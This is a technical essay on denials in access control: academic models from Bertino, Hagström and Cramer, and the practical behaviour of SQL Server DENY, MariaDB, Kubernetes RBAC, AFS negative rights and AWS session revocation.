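The prototype of the 1997 model simulated the authorization catalogs of a commercial database and needed only two additional columns, one for the sign of an authorization and one for whether it is blocked. When someone issues a denial, the database marks every grant it blocks, so an access check only has to look for an unmarked positive grant. Most of the extra work therefore happens when denials change, which makes sense if users access tables much more often than they issue denials. Bertino and colleagues describe the effect on the catalogs as marginal, but they give no timings.

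This simple check works because the model allows denials only on base tables, the stored tables from which views draw their data. Denials on views would make checking far harder, as Bertino, Jajodia and Samarati show with a table of project funding. In their example, Matt may read a view of the software projects but not a view of the private projects. Some projects are both, so when Matt queries the software view, the database would have to find and withhold the rows that also appear in the private view. In general, it would have to compare the definition of every view he queries with the definitions of all the views denied to him on the same tables. Both papers reject this as impractical.

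The owner can often get the same effect with a positive grant on a more carefully written view. For Matt, that would be a view of the software projects that aren't private. But the owner then has to foresee the exception when writing the view, and the grant doesn't prevent someone else from later giving Matt access to the private view.

By contrast, a denial on a base table in the 1997 model blocks the user's access to every view that draws on the table, directly or through other views. If somebody had granted D access to a view containing only a few harmless rows of T, B's denial would block that access too.

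### Denials in SeaView and ORION

Earlier systems handled denials differently, although the Andrew File System, a networked file system, already let them override grants. SeaView was a database design for classified data that SRI International and Gemini Computers developed for the US Air Force. *The SeaView Security Model* (Lunt, Denning and colleagues, 1990) represents a denial as a special access mode called "null", which overrides every other mode. It shuts a user out of an object entirely, so an administrator can't stop a user from inserting rows while still letting them read. A user's own authorizations also override those of the user's groups. If captains are denied access to an object but Kirk, a captain, has a personal grant, SeaView lets Kirk in, whereas the 1997 rule would keep him out.

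SeaView's revocation doesn't cascade, so B's denial of D would presumably survive if B lost authority. According to Bertino and colleagues, however, a user with the "grant" mode on a table can revoke any ordinary access mode from others, including "null", so another user could remove the denial. Changes to authorizations in SeaView affect only future accesses, so a denial does not interrupt an access already under way.

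ORION, an object-oriented database from the research consortium MCC, accepted authorizations only for groups. Its authorization model, which Bertino had helped to design, required every possible access to have a positive or negative authorization, either explicit or implied. Denying access to a group didn't deny it to the smaller groups within it, and a user had access if any of their groups had a valid grant. For example, Bill, a noncitizen employee, could read a table that was open to employees but denied to noncitizens. The model also rejected any operation that would create a conflict within a group's authorizations, so an administrator couldn't suspend a group's grant by adding a conflicting denial.

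### Strong and weak authorizations

The 1999 model by Bertino, Jajodia and Samarati develops an idea from ORION by letting the issuer mark each grant or denial as strong or weak. Only weak authorizations allow exceptions. An organization can reproduce the 1997 rule, which is one of several possible policies, by making every denial strong and every grant weak.

When a grant and a denial conflict, a strong authorization overrides a weak one. The database rejects any command that would make a strong grant and a strong denial apply to the same user for the same access, including a command that adds the user to a group. When both authorizations are weak, the more specific one prevails. An authorization for a member of a group is more specific than one for the group, at least where the group's authorization reaches the user only through that member. If neither is more specific, the database denies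 access.

In one of the paper's examples, Luke creates a table of evaluations of his company's consultants. He wants researchers to be able to read it, but not consultants, except for Matt. Luke issues a weak denial to the consultants and weak grants to the researchers and to Matt. Matt can read the table because his grant is more specific than the denial to his group. Tim is both a researcher and a consultant, and neither group contains the other, so the database denies him access. If Luke wants every researcher, including Tim, to have access regardless of their other groups, he can make the researchers' grant strong.

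The distinction also lets owners share administration without losing control. In another example, Luke lets the staff group manage who can read a table, but only through weak authorizations. He then issues a strong denial to Matt, which no member of staff can override with a weak grant. If a member of staff unfairly denies somebody else access, Luke can override that with a strong grant. In the 1997 model, he would have had to remove the authority behind the denial.

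This protection works only if Luke alone can issue strong authorizations. If he gave that power to a colleague who then issued a strong denial to Tim, the database would refuse Luke's strong grant to Tim until someone removed the denial. The owner is safe from such a denial, because creating the table gives the owner strong grants of every privilege on it, and a strong denial would conflict with them. But when a delegate loses administrative authority, recursive revocation still deletes the authorizations they issued, including denials.

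The 1999 model is in one respect weaker than the 1997 model at stopping someone who has been delegating access. It separates the right to use a table from the right to administer access to it, and no denial can override the right to administer. Bertino, Jajodia and Samarati chose this to avoid deciding what should happen to authorizations issued by an administrator whose authority was overridden. They also rule out a strong denial for anyone who holds administrative authority over the same privilege. In the 1997 model, B's single denial stops D from both reading the table and granting access to it. In the 1999 model, a weak denial still lets D grant access to others, and nobody can issue a strong denial against D until someone revokes D's administrative authority.

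## When several denials interact

Under the 1997 rule, a single denial from B blocks D, but D can block B just as easily. Other researchers have proposed denials that apply only to users further down the issuer's chain of grants. The effect of such a denial depends on the rest of the graph, including other denials, and two published definitions give access to users who should have been blocked.

### Resilience, and which record wins

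In *Revocations*, Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001) classified the revocation commands of earlier database systems by whether a revocation also affects people further down the chain of grants, whether it overrides grants from other users, and whether it is resilient. A denial is resilient if it overrules new grants until someone withdraws it. A deletion is not resilient, because a new grant undoes it.

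The effect of a denial depends on which record takes precedence when a grant and a denial conflict, which Hagström and colleagues left open. They gave two reasons for having denials, as Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum (2019) explain in *Technical report of "The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation"*. A denial can make a revocation last, and it can take rights away temporarily without deleting anything. If grants take precedence, B's denial of D blocks only B's own grant and C can still give D access, so denials are useful only for temporary removal. If the newest record takes precedence, denials don't make a revocation last either, because any later grant overrides them.

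If every denial overrides all grants, as in the 1997 model, denials are fully resilient. But B then cannot use a denial to suspend only B's own grant to D, because the denial would also override C's.

### Precedence for predecessors

A compromise is to give precedence to whoever comes earlier in the chain. *Resolving Conflicts in Authorization Delegations* (Ruan and Varadharajan, 2002) applied this rule to conflicts between grantors when one got the privilege from the other, directly or through intermediaries. In the running example, A's denial of F overrides D's grant to F because D's authority comes from A.

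Precedence for predecessors removes the worst abuse that the 1997 model allows. If D learns that B is planning a denial and denies B first, D's denial has no effect, because B's privilege doesn't come through D. But the rule also weakens B. B's denial of D at time 80 would have no effect on C's grant, since C doesn't depend on B. Only A can be sure of blocking someone's access, because everyone's authority starts with A.

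### Two denials that fail together

Hagström and colleagues use a test of independence to decide which grants a denial blocks. A user is independent of B if some chain of grants from the owner reaches that user without passing through B. B's denial of F blocks a grant to F if whoever made it is not independent of B. A user left without a working grant can no longer support grants to others, so the effect spreads down the chain.

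This test can fail when two people deny the same user. In the running example, A has granted the privilege to B and C, both of them have granted it to D, and D has granted it to F. Suppose B and C each discover that F is leaking data, and each denies F the privilege. Only two chains lead to F, A–B–D–F and A–C–D–F, and both contain someone who has denied F, so F should have no access.

A denial by B or C blocks D's grant to F only if every chain to D passes through whoever issued the denial. The chain A–C–D avoids B, and A–B–D avoids C, so neither denial blocks the grant and F can still read the table. D counts as independent of each denier only because the other supports it, yet both have rejected F.

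Cramer and colleagues described this flaw in a 2016 paper and called it a security threat. Either denial alone should leave F with access, because F still has a chain through the other manager. Together they should exclude F, but the definition treats each one separately.

*Dynamics in Delegation and Revocation Schemes* (Aucher, Barker and colleagues, 2011) had formalized the classification in logic and corrected a different mistake in Hagström and colleagues' test, which also counts chains that no longer work. Suppose A has already denied C, and B then denies F. The chain A–C–D no longer works, but the test still treats D as independent of B because of it, so F keeps access through B, who has just denied F. Aucher and colleagues count only working chains, which excludes F. However, their test still considers one issuer at a time, so F keeps access when B and C both deny F, because both chains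 to D work.

### The safe definition

Cramer, Ambrossio and Van Hertum (2015), in *A Logic of Trust for Reasoning about Delegation and Revocation*, had already introduced a definition that avoids both problems. It tests whole chains. Let E⁺ be the set of grants and E⁻ the set of denials, each written as a pair of issuer and recipient. A sequence of users v₀, …, vₙ is a good delegation chain if:

- v₀ is the owner
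- (vᵢ, vᵢ₊₁) ∈ E⁺ for every i from 0 to n − 1
- (vᵢ, vⱼ) ∉ E⁻ whenever 0 ≤ i ≤ j ≤ n

A chain is good if each user has granted the privilege to the next and no user in the chain has denied anyone later in it. A user has access if at least one good chain ends with that user. When B and C both deny F, neither chain to F is good, so F does not have access.

The definition uses no timestamps, so C's grant to D supports D's grant to E even though D's grant came first. The table shows three rules applied to the seven grants between users in the running example, assuming every denial comes after all the grants.

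| Denials issued | Who loses access under the 1997 rule | Under Hagström and colleagues' test | Under the safe definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| B denies D | D | nobody | nobody |
| D denies B | B | nobody | nobody |
| A denies D | D | D, E, F and G | D, E, F and G |
| B denies F | F | nobody | nobody |
| B and C deny F | F | nobody | F |

When A denies D, the 1997 rule stops only D, while the safe definition also stops everyone whose chains all pass through D. Under the safe definition, the owner can therefore stop the whole branch with a single record, and removing that record restores the branch with its grants intact.

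The 2015 paper supports the safe definition with a formal logic of trust that expresses people's reasons for delegating and revoking. Unlike the two earlier definitions, the safe one behaves as the logic requires. The strength of this support depends on the logic, which Cramer and Casini later called highly complex, with many debatable design choices. They said it was still an open question whether the logic captures what people expect of a revocation. The case of B and C can be judged without the logic, since few managers would expect F to keep access after both B and C had issued denials.

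### Why the safe answer can be slow to find

If there are only grants, a system can find out who has access by starting at the owner and marking each user it reaches. With the safe definition, it also has to record the path it took to each user.

Suppose B denies E and C denies G. E still has access through A–C–D–E and has granted the privilege to G. But G has no access, because C's denial of G blocks the route A–C–D–E–G and B's denial of E blocks A–B–D–E–G. To determine this, the system has to track the routes to E. The number of routes can double with each layer of the graph, so 30 layers of two users each would give more than a billion.

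Cramer and colleagues proved in 2016 that deciding whether a user has access under the safe definition is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Here the evidence is a good chain, which a computer can check by comparing every pair of users in it. Finding the chain may be much harder. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would solve them all, including many scheduling and routing problems. Nobody has found a fast method, and the known methods can take exponentially long in the worst case.

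The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about access. 3-SAT asks whether one can make each variable true or false so as to meet a list of conditions, each of which offers three alternatives. The paper's example has three variables and two conditions:

(a₁ or a₂ or a₃) and (not a₁ or a₂ or not a₃)

The first part of the graph represents the choice of values for the variables. The owner grants the privilege to two users, one standing for "a₁ is true" and the other for "a₁ is false". Both of them grant it to the same two users for a₂, who both grant it to the same two users for a₃, who both grant it to a user called SAT₀. Any chain from the owner to SAT₀ passes through one user from each pair, so it gives every variable a value.

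The second part represents the conditions. SAT₀ grants the privilege to three users, one for each alternative in the first condition, and all three grant it to SAT₁. SAT₁ then grants it to three more users, one for each alternative in the second condition, and all three grant it to SAT₂. A chain to SAT₂ therefore also includes a user for one alternative from each condition.

Denials connect the two parts. The user for "a₁ is true" denies every alternative that requires a₁ to be false, and the user for "a₁ is false" denies every alternative that requires it to be true. The other variables work the same way. A chain is good only if each alternative in it is true under the values chosen earlier. SAT₂ therefore has access exactly when some choice of values meets all the conditions.

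In the example, one chain can pass through the users that represent all three variables being true, then through a₁ in the first condition and a₂ in the second. No denial breaks this chain, so SAT₂ has access. If the chain went through "not a₁" in the second condition instead, the denial from "a₁ is true" would break it. The graph has 16 users. In general, a list of *n* conditions needs at most 10*n* + 2 users, so the translation is quick.

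This result concerns the worst case. The grants in an ordinary office are unlikely to resemble a 3-SAT problem, and Cramer and colleagues give no measurements from real systems. But the two unsafe definitions can always be evaluated in time quadratic in the number of users, while the safe one has no such guarantee.

### Short chains, hierarchies and temporary denials

Cramer and colleagues suggest two restrictions that make the safe definition manageable, and a practical method for systems that can't accept either.

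If an organization limits chains to *m* users, the system can try every sequence of up to *m* users and check whether it is a good chain. With *n* users, this takes time O(*n*ᵐ). This bound requires a limit fixed for the whole system. Some existing frameworks let each owner limit delegation depth but don't cap the number an owner may choose, so the bound doesn't apply to them.

Even with a fixed limit, the bound can be very large. For 1,000 users and chains of up to five, the length of the one from A to G, *n*ᵐ is 10¹⁵. A sensible program would do much less work, because the first and last users are known and it would follow only existing grants. Still, the guarantee is useful mainly where chains are very short.

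The other restriction arranges users in a hierarchy, called a rooted tree, in which everyone except the owner has exactly one direct superior. Only a direct superior may grant someone the privilege, but anyone higher up the same branch may deny it. Cramer and colleagues argue that a grant can wait for the boss's consent, but if a user turns out to be dangerous while the boss is away, the boss's boss should be able to act.

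In a tree, only one chain can lead to each user, so the system only has to check that every grant along that chain is in place and that no user in it has denied a later one. This takes time O(*d*²), where *d* is the user's depth, regardless of how many users there are elsewhere. For example, a chain of five users has ten pairs to check for denials. The problem with B and C can't arise either, because D would have only one of them as a superior. AI subagents form a tree if each has a single parent, but not if a specialist agent serves several orchestrators.

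Many organizations can't give up second sources such as C's grant to D. For these organizations, Cramer and colleagues propose treating every denial from someone other than the owner as temporary. B can deny F immediately, but must report the reasons to A. If A agrees, A also denies F, and B's denial becomes unnecessary. If A disagrees, the system removes B's denial. In normal conditions, nearly all denials on record would then come from the owner.

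Owners' denials are easy to handle because the owner is at the start of every chain. If the owner, A, denies B, no chain containing B can be good, so the system can leave B out of the graph and search the rest in the ordinary way. To answer requests quickly, it keeps a list of the users who have access and one good chain for each. Suppose the stored chains for D, E, F and G all pass through B when A denies B. The system removes all five users from the list and then looks for replacement chains. It finds one for D through C, then chains for E and F through D, and then one for G through E, so only B stays off the list. Such an update takes time at most cubic in the number of users.

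While a denial from anyone else is waiting for A's decision, the problem is NP-complete again. Cramer and colleagues recommend using a SAT solver, a program built for problems like 3-SAT, and dealing first with users who are currently requesting access. If the solver is too slow, those users may have to wait until A decides. The method therefore works well only if A, the owner, responds promptly, and it assumes that A can assess B's reasons.

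Under the 1997 model's simple rule, a denial blocks its target wherever the issuer sits in the graph, so the database never has to search for a good chain or work out how several denials combine. B's denial shuts out F whether or not C agrees. The drawback is that any user with the grant option can use a denial to overrule colleagues whose authority is unrelated to their own.

An organization can limit the power to issue denials by giving it to fewer people. Bertino and colleagues only suggested separating the right to deny from the right to grant, but Cramer and Casini build a similar separation into their framework. Anyone who can delegate may issue denials that follow precedence for predecessors. Issuing a denial that overrides every grant requires a separate permission, which the owner gives directly or through others who hold it.

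### When the order of actions changes the result

Cramer and Casini's example of a replacement grant that outlasts its original support also shows that the order of a denial and a deletion can change the result. In a version based on the running example without C, A has granted the privilege to B, B to D, and D to E. B wants to delete the grant to D, while A wants to deny D the privilege without affecting anyone else.

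In Hagström and colleagues' framework, a denial meant to affect only D comes with replacement grants for the people who depended on D, such as E. If A issues the denial first, E receives a new grant directly from A and keeps access when B later deletes the grant to D. If B deletes the grant first, D and E both lose access. A's later denial doesn't restore E's access, because D's grant to E no longer works and so isn't replaced.

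A and B did the same things for the same reasons in both cases, and possibly neither knew of the other's plan. Cramer and Casini argue that B's deletion should leave no trace of the deleted grant. When A acts first, a trace remains, because E's new grant exists only as a substitute for one that depended on B's grant. Under their own definition, which uses stand-ins called bridges, E loses access whether A or B acts first.

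The replacement grant causes this, and the 1997 denial doesn't create one. If A denies D under that model, D's grant to E stays on record and still depends on B. A later cascading revocation by B removes that grant, so E loses access whether or not A denied D first.

Deletions alone can cause a similar problem. Suppose A has granted the privilege to B and C, and B is about to grant it to C as well. A then revokes B's privilege with what Hagström and colleagues call a strong global delete, which also removes grants made by other people who depend on the revoker. If A acts before B, C is unaffected. If B grants the privilege to C first, the revocation deletes that grant. C then counts as having lost a permission, so the command also deletes A's own grant to C, and C ends up with no access because of the additional grant.

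There is also a dispute about what should happen to a denial when its issuer loses authority. Hagström and colleagues did not allow one denial to cancel another, because they "do not want a revocation to result in a subject having more permissions". But they did let a deletion remove denials, which can have that result. As in the 1997 model, D regains access if the owner deletes the authority behind B's denial, but not if the owner blocks that authority with another denial.

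Cramer and Casini hold that the choice between deletion and denial should affect only what happens after a later grant, not who has access immediately after the revocation. They cancel B's denial in both cases and consider it desirable that D regains access, since the owner no longer trusts B to make such decisions. That makes sense if B was abusing the right, but less so if B has only changed jobs and D really was dangerous.

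### Suspending someone without a denial

Temporary suspension was one of the two original reasons for having denials, but Cramer and Casini doubt that suspension requires them. They are discussing Hagström and colleagues' weak denials, which block only the issuer's own grants and so can't stop others from letting the user back in. They argue for deleting the issuer's grant instead and keeping the grants that the suspended user had made to others (the forward chain).

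Suppose again that D's only source is B. B deletes the grant to D, but D's grant to E and E's grant to G stay on record. No chain of grants from the owner reaches D, E or G any more, so all three lose access. If B grants D the privilege again, the old grants work again, and D and E don't have to reissue them.

In the implementation that Cramer and colleagues described in 2014, the system lifts a weak global denial by removing just one record. But if the revoker has also issued replacement grants to protect other users, the system must remove those too, so it has to label each replacement with the denial it belongs to.

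The System R and 1997 models would need changes to suspend users by keeping the forward chain. They delete grants that have lost their support, and their timestamps would prevent a new grant to D at time 100 from supporting D's grant to E at time 50. Cramer and Casini's framework has no such timestamps and can keep an unsupported grant on record until a working chain reaches it again.

E and G lose access while D is suspended this way, whereas a denial under the 1997 rule would let them keep it. The suspension also isn't resilient, because if C grants D the privilege before B lifts the suspension, D, E and G all regain access. This may not matter when D is on leave, but if D is under investigation, B needs a denial that C's grant can't override.

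## SQL Server's DENY and its cascade option

In SQL Server, Microsoft's relational database, DENY is an ordinary command alongside GRANT and REVOKE. Its most important difference from the 1997 denial is that it can also deny the privilege to people who received it from the target.

### GRANT, DENY and REVOKE

GRANT gives a user or role a privilege, which Microsoft calls a permission. DENY blocks the privilege, even for a user who would otherwise get it through a group or role. REVOKE removes a grant or a denial, according to Microsoft's *REVOKE (Transact-SQL)*, so it can increase access as well as reduce it. If user D is individually denied read access to table T but belongs to a role that can read it, revoking the denial lets D read T through the role.

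In the 1997 model, a denial overrides even a later grant, but in SQL Server a new GRANT removes an existing DENY of the same privilege on the same object. *Deny vs Revoke* (Fisher, 2014) explains that a DENY likewise replaces an earlier GRANT, leaving one rule. The most recent command therefore takes effect, which makes the denial much less resilient. If A denies D access to T and later reruns an old setup script that grants it, D can read the table again.

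SQL Server stores grants from different grantors as separate entries, but Microsoft doesn't specify whether a grant from C would remove a denial recorded in A's name. An administrator who needs to keep D out should test this.

A denial at a higher level is more durable. SQL Server groups tables into schemas, and a denial on a schema overrides a grant on a table inside it, even a grant made later. However, it also blocks D from every other table in the schema.

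MariaDB, an open-source relational database, added denials in version 13.1. Unlike in SQL Server, a later GRANT doesn't cancel a denial, because MariaDB's DENY creates a separate entry. An administrator normally removes that entry with another command, REVOKE DENY. MariaDB's DENY has no cascade option.

### Who can issue a denial

Under the 1997 model, anyone with the grant option can deny the privilege to others. SQL Server instead requires CONTROL permission, which gives broad authority over the object, or a higher permission that includes it. In the running example, B, C and D have only the select privilege with the grant option, so in SQL Server none of them could deny it to anyone. D couldn't prevent a denial by denying B first.

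This is close to the separation of granting from denying that Bertino and colleagues suggested. It also means that if B discovers that D is leaking data, B can't act alone and has to ask A, the table's owner, or an administrator.

MariaDB is more permissive. A user who has the grant option and the privilege concerned can issue or lift a denial. D could deny B the privilege first, as in the 1997 model, but A could then lift that denial, because MariaDB doesn't require the issuer to lift it.

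SQL Server's catalog doesn't always show who issued a denial. In an example from Microsoft's *DENY (Transact-SQL)*, Mary issues a denial with the clause "AS Raul", and the catalog records Raul as the denier. As with noncascading revocation, an auditor would need a separate log to find out who ran the statement.

### D under the 1997 rule and under DENY CASCADE

With the CASCADE option, SQL Server denies a privilege to the named user and to everyone that user granted it to. In an example from Microsoft's *DENY Server Permissions (Transact-SQL)*, Annika has granted other users the right to connect to the server, and one command denies that right to her and to them.

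DENY fails without CASCADE if the target holds the privilege with the grant option. Every grant in the running example carries the grant option, so A cannot deny D the select privilege on T without also denying it to others. Denying the privilege on the whole schema might avoid this, because D has no grant option at that level.

Suppose all eight grants are on record and A denies D at time 90. Under the 1997 model, only D loses access. With DENY CASCADE, E and F lose it too, because D granted the privilege to both.

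| | 1997 denial | SQL Server's DENY CASCADE |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses access | D | D, E and F, and possibly G |
| Who keeps access | A, B, C, E, F and G | A, B and C, and possibly G |
| If A grants D the privilege again | D stays blocked | D regains access |
| What A must do to restore service | lift one denial | remove each denial and replace the lost grants |

It is unclear whether the denial reaches G because Microsoft's definition covers the people to whom D granted the privilege but doesn't specify whether it also covers those who received it from them. G received the privilege from E, who holds the grant option, so a direct denial of E would have to cascade to G. This suggests that a denial reaching E through D would do the same. If it doesn't, G can still read the table and grant access to others. A should check G's access after the command and deny G separately if necessary.

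DENY CASCADE can also block people who would keep their access under a cascading revocation. Suppose A had also granted the privilege directly to F. A cascading revocation would leave that grant in place because it doesn't depend on D, but DENY CASCADE blocks F because D also granted F the privilege. A cascading revocation is therefore better for an administrator who wants to stop only access that depends on D.

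Restoring access takes more work in SQL Server than under the 1997 model. Fisher's account implies that someone must reissue any grant the denial replaced. A can do this with a new GRANT to each affected user, which also removes the denial. But if A grants the privilege to E and F directly, A replaces D as their grantor, much as in a noncascading revocation.

Removing all the denials at once is risky because, as Microsoft warns, a cascaded REVOKE of a privilege held with the grant option removes both grants and denials of that privilege. If A had a separate reason to deny F, the cleanup after D's suspension could remove that denial too. A would have to check each person on the branch before restoring access.

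### Exceptions to the rule that denials win

SQL Server's denials don't apply to an object's owner or to members of sysadmin, the role for server administrators. The 1997 model also exempts the owner. A denial therefore has no effect on a hijacked administrator account. Someone must first remove the account from the role or disable it.

DENY also applies to people with CONTROL permission on an object, but they can revoke permissions on that object. If they are denied only the right to read a table, they may therefore be able to remove the denial. To keep them out, an administrator would need to withdraw their CONTROL permission too.

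MariaDB's developers considered and rejected a privilege that would let a superuser ignore denials. They argue in their design notes that an administrator can lift a mistaken denial or, if necessary, restart the server with permission checks switched off. Without the privilege, however, a lockout is more likely. If someone denies the update privilege on everything to PUBLIC, which includes every account, even the main administrator cannot lift the denial with REVOKE DENY. Somebody then has to delete the entry directly from the system table, which also removes every other denial on PUBLIC.

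One exception in SQL Server is that a denial on a table doesn't override a grant on one of its columns. If D has a grant on the salary column of a staff table, D may still be able to read salaries after A denies D access to the table. The order of the commands may matter. Microsoft's documentation for SQL Server 2005 advised administrators to issue column permissions after table permissions to make sure the column permissions took effect. A column grant made after the denial is therefore the most likely to take effect despite it.

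Microsoft calls this an inconsistency that it has kept for backward compatibility and will remove in a future release. It made the same promise in the SQL Server 2008 documentation. Administrators can already make the table denial take precedence with a setting described in Microsoft's *common criteria compliance enabled server configuration option*. Anyone relying on a table denial should check this setting and look for column grants.

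A user may also gain implicit permission to read a table through ownership chaining, as Kelley notes in *Understanding GRANT DENY and REVOKE in SQL Server*. When a view and its underlying table have the same owner, SQL Server checks the user's permission on the view but not on the table. D could therefore read rows of T, despite the denial, through a view that A owns and has let D read. The 1997 denial would also block access through such views, but in SQL Server an administrator has to find them and deny access to each one separately.

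### Kubernetes leaves deny rules out

Some systems do without denials. Databricks, a data platform, has a DENY command for its hive_metastore catalog, but its documentation page *DENY* lists the command as unsupported in Unity Catalog, the company's newer data governance system. Kubernetes, which runs software across clusters of machines, has no deny rules in its role-based access control (RBAC). A role's permissions are "purely additive", according to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, so RBAC has never needed a rule for conflicts between grants and denials.

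The project's documentation states this rule without arguing for it. A 2025 conference presentation by Käldström and Hausler, *Tools and Strategies for Making the Most of Kubernetes Access Control*, offers a partial explanation. Hausler co-chairs the Kubernetes group responsible for authorization. They describe RBAC as fast, safe and analyzable, but less expressive than the alternatives. They don't attribute these qualities to the absence of deny rules, but the connection is plausible. When every rule only adds access, an auditor who finds one rule that permits a request doesn't have to look for another that cancels it.

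FreeIPA's 2011 *Proposal* made a more explicit case. It recommended that FreeIPA, which manages user accounts and logins, drop deny rules from the system that decides who may log in to which machines. The main practical argument was that an offline machine may not have a full list of a user's groups. If the list is missing a group that grants access, the machine wrongly refuses the user, but if it is missing a group that is denied access, the machine may wrongly let the user in.

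According to the proposal, allow rules alone can also reproduce any combination of allow and deny rules. This is true of who has access at a given moment, but as Bertino and colleagues objected, another administrator can still add an allow rule later.

Allow rules can also take a lot of work to maintain. For example, a program may need to read everything in a Kubernetes cluster except secrets, such as passwords and keys. A guide on DEV Community suggests listing all the resource types, removing the forbidden ones and generating a role from the rest. Someone then has to update the role whenever the cluster gains a new type that the program needs. MariaDB cites the same problem with new tables as a reason for adding DENY, but it warns administrators against granting everything and then using denials to correct the result.

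### Denying requests after RBAC has allowed them

Kubernetes users who need a denial can add one outside RBAC. After a request passes authorization, admission controllers check its contents before the cluster stores any change. They can reject a request but can't grant access. Giant Swarm's *Restricting cluster-admin permissions* describes how the company's command-line tool deleted more resources than intended. The company could release a corrected version but couldn't make every administrator install it. RBAC couldn't remove the permission from people with full administrative rights, so the company blocked the deletions with an admission rule.

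Admission controllers check writes, such as creating or deleting an object, but not ordinary reads. Every grant in the running example is for reading, so an admission rule modeled on A's denial wouldn't stop D from reading.

It also requires an administrator to grant too much and then take part of it back. *KEP-5681* (Käldström, 2025), a proposal to change Kubernetes authorization, lists the problems this causes. The administrator has to identify the same users in two policies and activate the denial before the grant, or the users briefly have too much access. Users who check their permissions in Kubernetes don't see the admission rule, so they discover it only when a request fails. Anyone allowed to create these rules can block every write to the cluster until an administrator removes the rule, so the power to deny needs as much protection here as in the 1997 model.

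Kubernetes can deny requests, including reads, earlier in the process, during authorization. It can consult several authorization components in order, each of which may allow a request, deny it or give no opinion. According to the Kubernetes authorization documentation, the first component to allow or deny a request decides the outcome. An organization can therefore put its own component ahead of RBAC and have it deny D's requests. If the component comes after RBAC, Kubernetes doesn't consult it about requests that RBAC has already allowed. Käldström and Hausler note that some Kubernetes distributions don't let customers configure such components.

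RBAC itself remains additive, but Käldström's proposal would let these components attach conditions to their decisions, including conditions that deny a request. If a component's allow and deny conditions both match, the denial takes precedence. Kubernetes 1.37 includes an early version, off by default, that initially covers writes and some connections but not ordinary reads.

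## Denying credentials that cannot be recalled in time

In the databases described so far, the system that stores the grants also checks them, so a deleted grant soon stops working. In many networked systems, one service confirms who a user is and issues a credential, a piece of data that other servers accept until it expires. Anyone who copies the credential can use it, and the issuer can't recall the copies. An administrator can instead issue a denial. The servers then refuse requests made with the credential but still treat it as genuine, much as the 1997 model keeps a blocked grant on record.

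### Negative rights in the Andrew File System

The Andrew File System (AFS), which Carnegie Mellon University and IBM developed in the 1980s, lets people at many computers share files stored on central servers. Its open-source successor, OpenAFS, still supports denials. Each directory's access list has two sections, one for normal rights and one for negative rights. Each entry names a user or group and one or more of seven permissions: read files (r), list the directory (l), insert new files (i), delete files (d), write to existing files (w), lock files (k) and administer the access list (a).

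According to OpenAFS's *The AFS ACL Permissions*, the system first adds up the normal rights of the user and all the user's groups. It then subtracts any negative rights that apply to the user or those groups:

rights = (all normal rights) − (all negative rights)

The order in which people made the entries doesn't matter. Unlike a new GRANT in SQL Server, a new normal right can't cancel a denial.

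In an example from OpenAFS's *Changing an ACL*, Terry has a directory called "plans". Everyone may list it and read its files (rl), and Terry's team has every permission except administering the list (rlidwk). Terry notices that Pat, a member of the team, has been making inappropriate changes to files. Without removing Pat from the team, Terry adds a negative entry for w and d. Pat's rights are now:

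({r, l} ∪ {r, l, i, d, w, k}) − {w, d} = {r, l, i, k}

Pat can still read files and add new ones but can't change or delete existing ones. The rest of the team notices no difference.

Pat can't lift the denial or deny Terry in return, because only Terry and the system's administrators have the required administer permission here. Bertino and colleagues describe a stricter original design, in which only a file's owner could grant or revoke access to it. Unlike the 1997 model, neither version lets ordinary users deny each other access.

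Negative rights don't always work, however. If Terry denied Pat the right to read, the entry would be useless, because everyone can read the directory, including anonymous users. Pat could discard the token that identifies Pat to the server and read the files anonymously. For the denial to work, Terry would first have to stop anonymous users from reading.

AFS can also give rights to a computer, identified by its network address. File servers have traditionally calculated the computer's rights separately from the user's and allowed any access that either set of rights permits. If one of the team's computers had write access to the directory, Pat could change files from that computer despite the denial.

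### Why removing Pat from the team takes longer

OpenAFS recommends keeping people out more simply, by not giving them the permission. But Pat's permissions come from the team, so Terry would have to remove Pat from the team or reduce the whole team's rights.

AFS works out a user's group memberships at login, according to the University of Edinburgh's manual page for *pts removeuser*, the command that removes users from groups. A removed user with a valid token therefore keeps the group's privileges until they discard the token or log in again.

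In the OpenAFS mailing-list thread *pts removeuser not resulting in loss of access*, an administrator reported that a user removed from a group could still read and write the group's files until the user's tokens expired, which could take seven days. The reply explained that a file server gets the user's list of groups from a separate Protection Service whenever the user's computer opens a new connection. The Protection Service can't notify the file server when the list changes, and checking the list on every request would slow the system considerably.

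Changing the access list avoids this delay. AFS then discards any stored decisions about access to the file, according to MIT CSAIL's *AFS Protection Groups*. Terry's denial therefore works even though Pat's token is still valid and the server still counts Pat as a member of the team. Terry could also remove Pat from the team, then delete the denial a week later, when the old token must have expired.

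However, each negative entry covers only one directory, because subdirectories have their own lists. If the team had access to 40 directories, Terry would need 40 entries to block Pat from all of them, whereas removing Pat from the team would eventually do the same. Negative rights are therefore most useful for protecting a few sensitive directories while the group change takes effect.

### Temporary credentials in Amazon Web Services

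In Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing platform, people and programs often work through roles, which are sets of permissions that several users can take on, or "assume". Anyone who assumes a role receives temporary credentials for a session, which lasts one hour by default and up to 12 hours if an administrator allows it.

A long session saves users from logging in repeatedly, but it makes removing their access harder. On its security blog, AWS gives the example of an employee, John Doe, who assumes a role at 8 AM for 12 hours. At 9 AM, the company revokes his access at its identity provider, the service that confirms who its employees are. John can keep using AWS until 8 PM because the identity provider cannot control credentials that AWS has already issued.

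AWS temporary security credentials remain valid until they expire, but AWS checks the permissions behind them on every request, and an administrator can change those permissions at any time. Two pages of AWS documentation seem to disagree about whether this is possible because they use "revoke" in different senses. *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that the credentials "cannot be revoked", while *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* gives instructions for revoking them.

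A denial can be more selective than the simplest change, which would be to delete the role or its permissions. Deletion would stop John, but it would also stop everyone else who uses the role, even if they logged in again.

### Denying credentials issued before a given time

When an administrator chooses "Revoke active sessions", AWS attaches a policy to the role called AWSRevokeOlderSessions. The policy denies every action on every resource, on one condition:

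issue time of the credentials < cutoff time

AWS can check the issue time of the temporary credentials behind each request, so one policy covers all of them, and the administrator doesn't have to identify the credentials or find out who has copied them.

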